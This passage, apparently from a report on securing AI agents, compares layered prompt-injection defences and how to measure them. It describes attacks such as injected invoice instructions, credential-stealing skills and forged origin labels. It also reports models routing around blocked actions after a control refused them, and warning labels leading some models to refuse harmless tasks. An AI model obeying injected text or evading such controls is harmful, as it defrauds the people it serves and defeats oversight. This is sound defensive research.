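In the second row, the Validator approved every unsafe task, but the Executor carried out none of them. The attacker controlled the Validator throughout, and the checks still worked because the oracle applies its own rules regardless of what the Validator approves. The accounts office gets the same protection if its payment server applies rule 4 itself. The server will then refuse the €8,400 payment no matter how many times a misled invoice agent approves it.

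To test the two checks separately, Safin and colleagues repeated the first attack with one seed (60 runs per setting). With only the token check, every unsafe task went through, as it had with no checks. With only the oracle, none did. The attacker had the signing key, so the forged tokens were valid. A token check should stop an attacker without the key, but the researchers did not test that case.

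The zero in the table is weak evidence of how well a company's own policy would work. In the main runs, the oracle used the same safe and unsafe labels that decided the score, so its decisions could not differ from them. Safin and colleagues then wrote a separate list of permitted actions without using the labels, and again no unsafe task went through. But the same team had written the tasks, and the new list happened to match the labels on all 60. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed check can contain a compromised reviewer, but a real policy with a missing rule would let the corresponding attack through.

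The false approval in a document was so conspicuous that it led the Validator to reject about half of the legitimate tasks. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% is within the variation between seeds. The token and oracle can't explain it, because they can only block tasks that the Validator has approved.

Adding a guardrail called the Observer helped much more. It is a separate model call that removes false claims of approval before the Validator reads the text. It cut the share of safe tasks wrongly blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator also became more permissive, approving three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), but the fixed checks stopped all three. Subtler false approvals would be harder for the Observer to detect.

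### AgentWard's argument for varied mechanisms

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTWARD* that layers can avoid shared blind spots if they work on different principles, examine different evidence and intervene in different ways. A later layer should also check a call itself, even if an earlier one has allowed it.

They built a prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. OpenClaw could use the help. Ge examined its source code in March and found that its sandbox was off by default, its limits on behaviour were only text in the prompt, and a compromised agent could overwrite its log. AgentWard adds five layers:

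| Layer | What it protects | Check in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation scan | Plug-ins, settings and permissions | Looks for malicious skills and unsafe settings |
| Input sanitisation | Text entering the model's input | Looks for attacks in tool results |
| Cognition protection | Memory and stored state | Looks for suspicious edits to memory files |
| Decision alignment | The plan before the agent acts | Has a judge model review the agent's response |
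| Execution control | Files, services and networks | Matches tool calls against patterns for dangerous commands |

Zhang and colleagues recommend fixed rules for the first and last layers, and models that interpret meaning for the three between them. One of their two case studies shows how the layers are meant to work together. A user installs a skill, a package of instructions and code, that contains disguised commands to steal credentials. The first layer finds a mismatch between the skill's description and its contents, but not enough evidence to block the skill, so it records a warning. When the agent later plans to read a sensitive file during an ordinary programming task, the decision layer checks that plan more closely because of the warning. The execution layer then blocks the attempt to read the file.

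The case studies include no attack success or false alarm rates, so they illustrate the argument without testing it. Yang's measurements, described earlier, partly support it, because text-pattern matching and a judge model shared far fewer misses than two judge models did. But layers with different detection methods can still depend on the same component. All five AgentWard layers receive their information through one adapter in OpenClaw's plug-in system, so an attacker who disabled the adapter would disable all of them.

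The prototype is also narrower than the design. The full execution layer would include least privilege, traffic monitoring and the ability to undo changes, while the prototype mainly looks for dangerous commands. A payment to a fraudster's account is an ordinary payment call, so that check would probably miss it.

### MAAIS and Microsoft's design patterns

Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, cover more ground with MAAIS, a framework for a company's security staff. Its seven layers are:

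- infrastructure, such as hardware, networks and the software supply chain;
- data, including its origin and who may read it;
- the model, including defences against tampering;
- agent execution, including sandboxes and limits on tools;
- accountability, including documentation and human oversight;
- user and access management;
- monitoring and audit.

The framework lists controls for each layer but leaves the company to implement them. To validate it, Arora and Hastings matched the layers to 12 tactics in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. For example, they assigned credential theft to user and access management, and data theft to the data and infrastructure layers. They call this a preliminary exercise, and it involved no attacks on a working system. The mapping can help a company notice a tactic that nobody is responsible for, but it does not show that the assigned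 layer would stop it.

Microsoft divides the problem differently in Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*. It names four layers: the model, a safety system of filters and monitoring, the application that sets the agent's permissions, and "positioning", which means telling users what the agent can and can't do. Microsoft considers the application layer decisive because it is the only one that a company building an agent fully controls. It recommends four patterns for that layer:

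1. Give each agent a narrow job, as engineers do with the small services that make up a large web application. The accounts office would keep its invoice and payment agents separate.
2. Start with no permissions and grant each one explicitly, preferably only for the duration of a task.
3. Write the conditions for human approval in code. If the model decides when to ask, an attacker's text may persuade it not to.
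4. Give each agent its own identity, distinct from the user's.

In tests by Yao and colleagues, models often filled in a tool's "confirm" argument themselves, which supports the third pattern. Safin and colleagues' oracle also supports keeping permission decisions outside the model. Microsoft's page includes no test results for the four patterns together, and no estimate of how many attacks they would stop or how much legitimate work they would delay.

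### Coverage and test conditions

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Fixed rules | Model-based parts | What its authors built | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered Governance Architecture | Sandbox, tokens, log | Judge of each call | Prototype | 1,081 labelled calls, 100 of them through all layers |
| SafeHarness | Signatures, risk tiers, tokens, risk scores, rollback | Rewriting of suspicious text, judge of doubtful calls | Working code | 200 tasks with simulated tools |
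| Safin and colleagues' pipeline | Tokens, policy oracle | Validator, Observer | Working pipeline | 60 tasks on a sandboxed database |
| AgentWard | Patterns for dangerous commands | Judge of the agent's responses | OpenClaw plug-in | Two case studies, without rates |
| MAAIS | Access controls and audit logs, listed only | Not specified | Framework on paper | Mapping to 12 attack tactics |
| Microsoft's patterns | Permissions, approval conditions | Model training, content filters | Published guidance | No tests reported |

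Set against the five layers that the accounts office uses, each design has gaps:

| Design | Identity | Access rules | Tool governance | Guardrails | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered Governance Architecture | Agents only | Token permissions | No | Yes | Log only |
| SafeHarness | No | Yes | Signed descriptions | Yes | Counts violations |
| Safin and colleagues' pipeline | Signed approvals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
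| AgentWard | No | Partly | Scans plug-ins | Yes | Partly |
| MAAIS | Yes | Yes | Supply chain controls | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's patterns | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tool governance is the layer most often missing from the six designs. Three leave it out, and none of the others covers a tool from review through updates to retirement. None of the designs with measured results compares an agent's behaviour with a record of its normal work, so anomaly detection is the next largest gap in that group. Those designs also do little to establish which person an agent is acting for. All six designs include guardrails, although these are the layer most exposed to an attacker's wording.

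The tests were also much simpler than real office work. SafeHarness's tools returned simulated replies, and Ge's judges assessed calls written out as text. Safin and colleagues recorded real changes, but only to a sandboxed copy of old email records. None of the measured rates comes from an agent connected to a live mailbox or payment system, where invoices can be incomplete, services can fail and clerks have other work to do.

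## Measuring which layer stopped an attack

An attack success rate alone is of little use for choosing layers, even when the test is fully realistic. Suppose the accounts office sends its agent 100 malicious test invoices and no money moves. The model may have refused the hidden instructions, in which case the protection could disappear when the office changes models. Rule 4 may have blocked the payments, and it would still do so with a different model. Or the instructions may have been so clumsy that even an unprotected agent would have ignored them, in which case the test provides no evidence that any layer works.

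Weak attacks are a problem in published tests. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, ran Progent, the permission system described earlier, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. On the workspace tasks, no attack succeeded whether Progent was on or off. In the run they examined, the user had asked about appointments, and the agent read the injected instruction, ignored it and answered the question.

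An agent can ignore an instruction without recognising it as illegitimate. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates these two behaviours and notes that a single resistance figure combines them. An agent that only ignores irrelevant text may still follow an instruction that fits its task, such as a change of bank details when it is processing invoices.

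### Four outcomes in 900 trials

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, replaced the single rate with four outcomes. Han tested three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five models from Chinese companies. Three attacks, sent as messages from another agent, were tried 20 times on each of the 15 combinations. A gateway recorded everything that passed between the agent program and the model, so Han could see whether the model had complied before anything else intervened.

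| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack, then abandoned it | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model carried out the attack, but the agent software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

A conventional report would give only the 27.0%. The 9.1% makes the agent software look almost useless, but software can only block attacks that get past the model. The model fully carried out 82 + 243 = 325 attacks, and the software blocked

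82 / 325 ≈ 25%

of them. For every attack it stopped at that point, three got through.

The quarter is less certain than the 27.0%. A language model classified each trial twice, and a person decided the 94 trials where its two classifications differed or were inconclusive. In a sample of 90 trials that people also classified, the model identified every successful attack and classified about 94% of all trials correctly. But Han notes that abandoned and blocked attacks are easy to confuse, and the quarter depends on telling them apart. The share blocked also varies with the test. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), a follow-up that used one of the three attacks in 1,200 trials, reports that the software blocked 234 of the 574 attacks the model carried out, or 41%.

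### The same models in different agent programs

Each agent program ran the same five models against the same attacks, 300 times in all:

| Agent program | Model refused | Abandoned or blocked | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

The models refused more often in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, yet nearly twice as many attacks succeeded in Claude Code. OpenClaw did better because more attacks failed there after the model had started to comply. For example, one attack on Kimi K2.7 Code succeeded in all 20 Claude Code trials but in none of the 20 OpenClaw trials, even though the model complied in every OpenClaw trial.

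These figures are a poor guide to which program is safest in ordinary use. Claude Code has no built-in support for messages from other agents, so Han had to add it. None of the programs limited what an authenticated sender could ask for, and Han had tuned the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes. The comparison is stronger evidence that a model's resistance depends on the software around it. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and program, GLM-5.3 in OpenClaw, withstood all three attacks, so withstanding one attack is weak evidence that a combination will withstand another.

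The recordings also suggest why the software blocked so few attacks. After a control refused an action, the model often tried to get the same result another way. A block helps only if it covers every route to that result. For example, stopping an accounts office's agent from editing bank details with the supplier tool achieves little if a bulk import can overwrite the same field. A rule in the supplier database would cover both routes.

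### Warning labels on untrusted content

Hermes puts a warning in front of each message from another agent, instructing the model to treat it as untrusted. OpenClaw only identifies where the message came from, and Claude Code adds nothing. To find out whether the warning explained Hermes's higher refusal rate, Han replaced it with neutral wording. Han also added warnings to two kinds of content that Hermes does not label: tool descriptions and stored memories. Each figure below is the attack success rate in 20 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

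| Source of the malicious content | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| Tool | 95% | 0% |
| Memory of an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

Labels are easy to add, and these effects are large. However, Han chose this model and attack because the three agent programs had differed most on them, so the effects are probably smaller with other models and attacks. Zero successes in 20 runs is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

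The follow-up study used all five models and added labels to OpenClaw and Claude Code. It also tested what happens when the attacker's message includes a false claim to come from the user. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the model failed to refuse:

| Agent program | No label | Origin only | Warning | Warning, with a false claim of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
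| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | Not tested | 72% | 34% | 52% |

The warning worked much better than a plain statement of origin, but in Claude Code and Hermes the false claim cancelled much of the benefit. An attacker can write a label too, because it is only text. Han concludes that the source needs authentication outside the message, such as a signature. The per-message identity checks in aiAuthZ provide such authentication.

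The warning's effect on legitimate work also varied by program and model. OpenClaw completed all its harmless test tasks with and without the warning, though one kind took 13 to 19 seconds longer with it. In Claude Code, the warning cut the completion rate for a harmless change of settings from 95% to 15% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 100% to 0% with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 refused the task itself, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually attempted it and the program's file protection blocked it. An overall completion rate would hide this difference, which affects the remedy. The company could reword the label for GLM-5.3 but would have to look at the file rules for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

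Part of the labels' measured benefit may have come from something other than the labels. When Han repeated the earlier test of OpenClaw without a warning, the same attack succeeded 73% of the time, up from 35%, although none of the model providers had announced a new release. Han then alternated trials with no label and trials with only an origin label within a single day. The origin label lowered the success rate from 83% to 77% in OpenClaw and from 63% to 50% in Claude Code, differences small enough to be due to chance. Han did not retest the stronger warning in this way.

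### Two stacks with the same zero

Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, argues that two defences with identical success rates can offer different guarantees, depending on what their verdicts rest on. Yin grades defences by that basis:

| Level | Basis of the verdict | Example | Expected weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model's own judgement | Safety instructions in the prompt | Text that persuades the model |
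| 1 | Rules written by a designer | Keyword filter | Rewording |
| 2 | A fact or record outside the model | Confirmation logged by the platform | Forged records and cases they do not cover |
| 3 | One property that software can guarantee | Limits on where data may flow | Harm within the limits |
| 4 | All the specified properties of one domain | Formally verified financial contract | Properties nobody specified |
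| 5 | Every possible case | None, because Yin considers it impossible | – |

To test the idea, Yin built two stacks of two layers each. In the confirmation stack, a high-risk action needs a confirmation that the platform has recorded, and its arguments must stay within set limits. The prompt stack adds safety instructions to the prompt and filters keywords. Yin ran both on a small agent with a DeepSeek model, using 360 attacks (30 scenarios in 12 wordings) and 20 legitimate tasks:

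| Defence | Attacks in which the model proposed the harmful action | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Safety instructions only | 21.9% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter only | 49.2% | 20.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Recorded confirmation only | 49.7% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Argument limits only | 49.4% | 6.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt stack | 23.3% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
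| Confirmation stack | 49.7% | 0% | 20 of 20 |

Neither stack let an attack succeed, but only the confirmation stack was usable. Its controls refused the harmful action each time the model proposed it. Under the prompt stack, the model still proposed the action in almost a quarter of attacks but usually left out details that the tool needed, so nothing happened. That protection depends on how this model behaves, and another model may behave differently.

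Recorded confirmation stopped every attack by itself, so these results don't show that the confirmation stack needs both of its layers. Yin says the layers are not redundant, because one controls whether an action may run and the other controls what it may touch, and that is plausible. The perfect completion rate also rests on only 20 tasks, so the true rate could be as low as 84%. At that rate, an office with 1,000 invoices a month would have 160 failures a month.

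Yin then let an attacker rewrite each failed attack over seven rounds. The attack success rate rose to 83% against the keyword filter and 30% against the argument limits. It stayed at zero against recorded confirmation, even though the attacker got the model to propose the harmful action in 83% of cases. It also stayed at zero against the safety instructions, and further attempts to break them failed, but Yin predicts that a stronger attacker would succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support for this prediction. It describes an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from nine defended configurations, but not from agents making payments. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while a check in ordinary program code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

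On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the two stacks looked much more alike. Each row covers 576 runs:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Prompt stack | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Confirmation stack | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| AgentDojo's own tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The prompt stack no longer stopped every attack, as Yin's argument would predict. But it completed as many tasks as the undefended agent, after completing none in Yin's own test. The difference between the 1.9% and 0.5% attack success rates is 11 successful attacks against three, which could be chance. On AgentDojo's travel, workspace and messaging tasks, the confirmation stack made no significant difference to attack success.

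Yin also tested a different control on the banking tasks, replacing recorded confirmations with a list of six known account numbers. Like the list in Kodathala's gateway, it blocked legitimate payments to new payees. All three successful attacks changed a password, an action with no payee to check. Yin also found a mistake that no success rate had revealed. The control never checked the recipients of emails, because it looked for a field called "recipient" and the email tool's field was called "recipients".

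Yin is the paper's only author and built the agent, the scenarios and all four defences. Language models from a single family did the blind grading by level, and no other person checked it. The graders agreed on 20 of 22 defences, so the scale is fairly easy to apply consistently, but Yin acknowledges that agreement doesn't show the levels are right. The scale is most useful for deciding what to attack. If a zero rests on the model's judgement, the next test should try to change that judgement.

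### What a sound evaluation should report

For the accounts office, a useful test report would contain at least these measurements:

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Result at each layer | Where each attack stopped, and how many succeed with no defence |
| Contribution of each layer | Success rate with that layer removed, and with that layer alone |
| Strength of the attacker | Number of attempts, and what the attacker knew about the defences |
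| Useful work | Share of genuine invoices paid correctly |
| False alarms | Genuine payments held, and requests sent to the clerk |
| Delay | Typical and longest time added to a payment |

Counting where attacks stop is not enough to measure a layer's contribution. The 451 attacks that the models refused in Han's main study never reached the agent software, which might have blocked many of them or none. The office can test its access rules separately by sending harmful payment requests straight to them, as if the model had already complied. Safin and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a reviewing agent with code that approved everything.

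The count should also identify the action at which a control could have intervened. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) pairs 479 attacked runs with the legitimate runs they came from, and notes that harmful and ordinary actions occur in the same run. Knowing that a run contained an attack therefore doesn't show when a monitor had enough evidence to act. In the furniture fraud, stopping the edit to the bank details is much better than noticing the problem after the payment.

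Removing layers one at a time can make a useful backup look worthless. In Yin's first test, removing the argument limits from the confirmation stack would change nothing, because confirmation alone stopped every attack. Yet the limits alone cut successful attacks from 33.3% to 6.7%, so they would matter a great deal if confirmation failed. Testing each layer on its own, as well as removing it from the full stack, reveals this. For five layers, that takes 12 of the 32 possible configurations: the full stack, no defence, five with one layer missing and five with one layer alone.

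The attacks have to adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and co-authors (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. The increase can be smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with one small model, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

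A report should state how many attempts the attacker had, because more attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget tested.

An adaptive attack can also fail because it is weak. Narisetty and colleagues disguised malicious actions as routine steps to fool the model that writes Progent's policies. The disguised attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to carry out the actions. They did not test the disguised attack on an undefended agent, so it is harder to tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. They also sell security tools built on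 the same approach as Progent, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Their study shows why a defence's drawbacks belong in the same report. Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Completed tasks and false alarms need to be counted separately, because an agent may recover from a wrongly blocked call and finish the job, or fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. The clerk's approvals also need to be counted, since a stack that sends her every payment would have a very low attack success rate but save her very little work.

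Scoring mistakes can distort all of these figures. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their grading model sometimes declined to judge an output, most often when the attack had worked. Counting those cases as failed attacks would have understated success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points. In Yin's runs, AgentDojo's official checks missed 11 attacks that had reached a tool. The accounts office can avoid many of these mistakes by comparing the supplier database and the bank's payment queue before and after each test. It should alternate between the configurations it is comparing on the same day, and repeat the test regularly even if the model's provider has announced no change.
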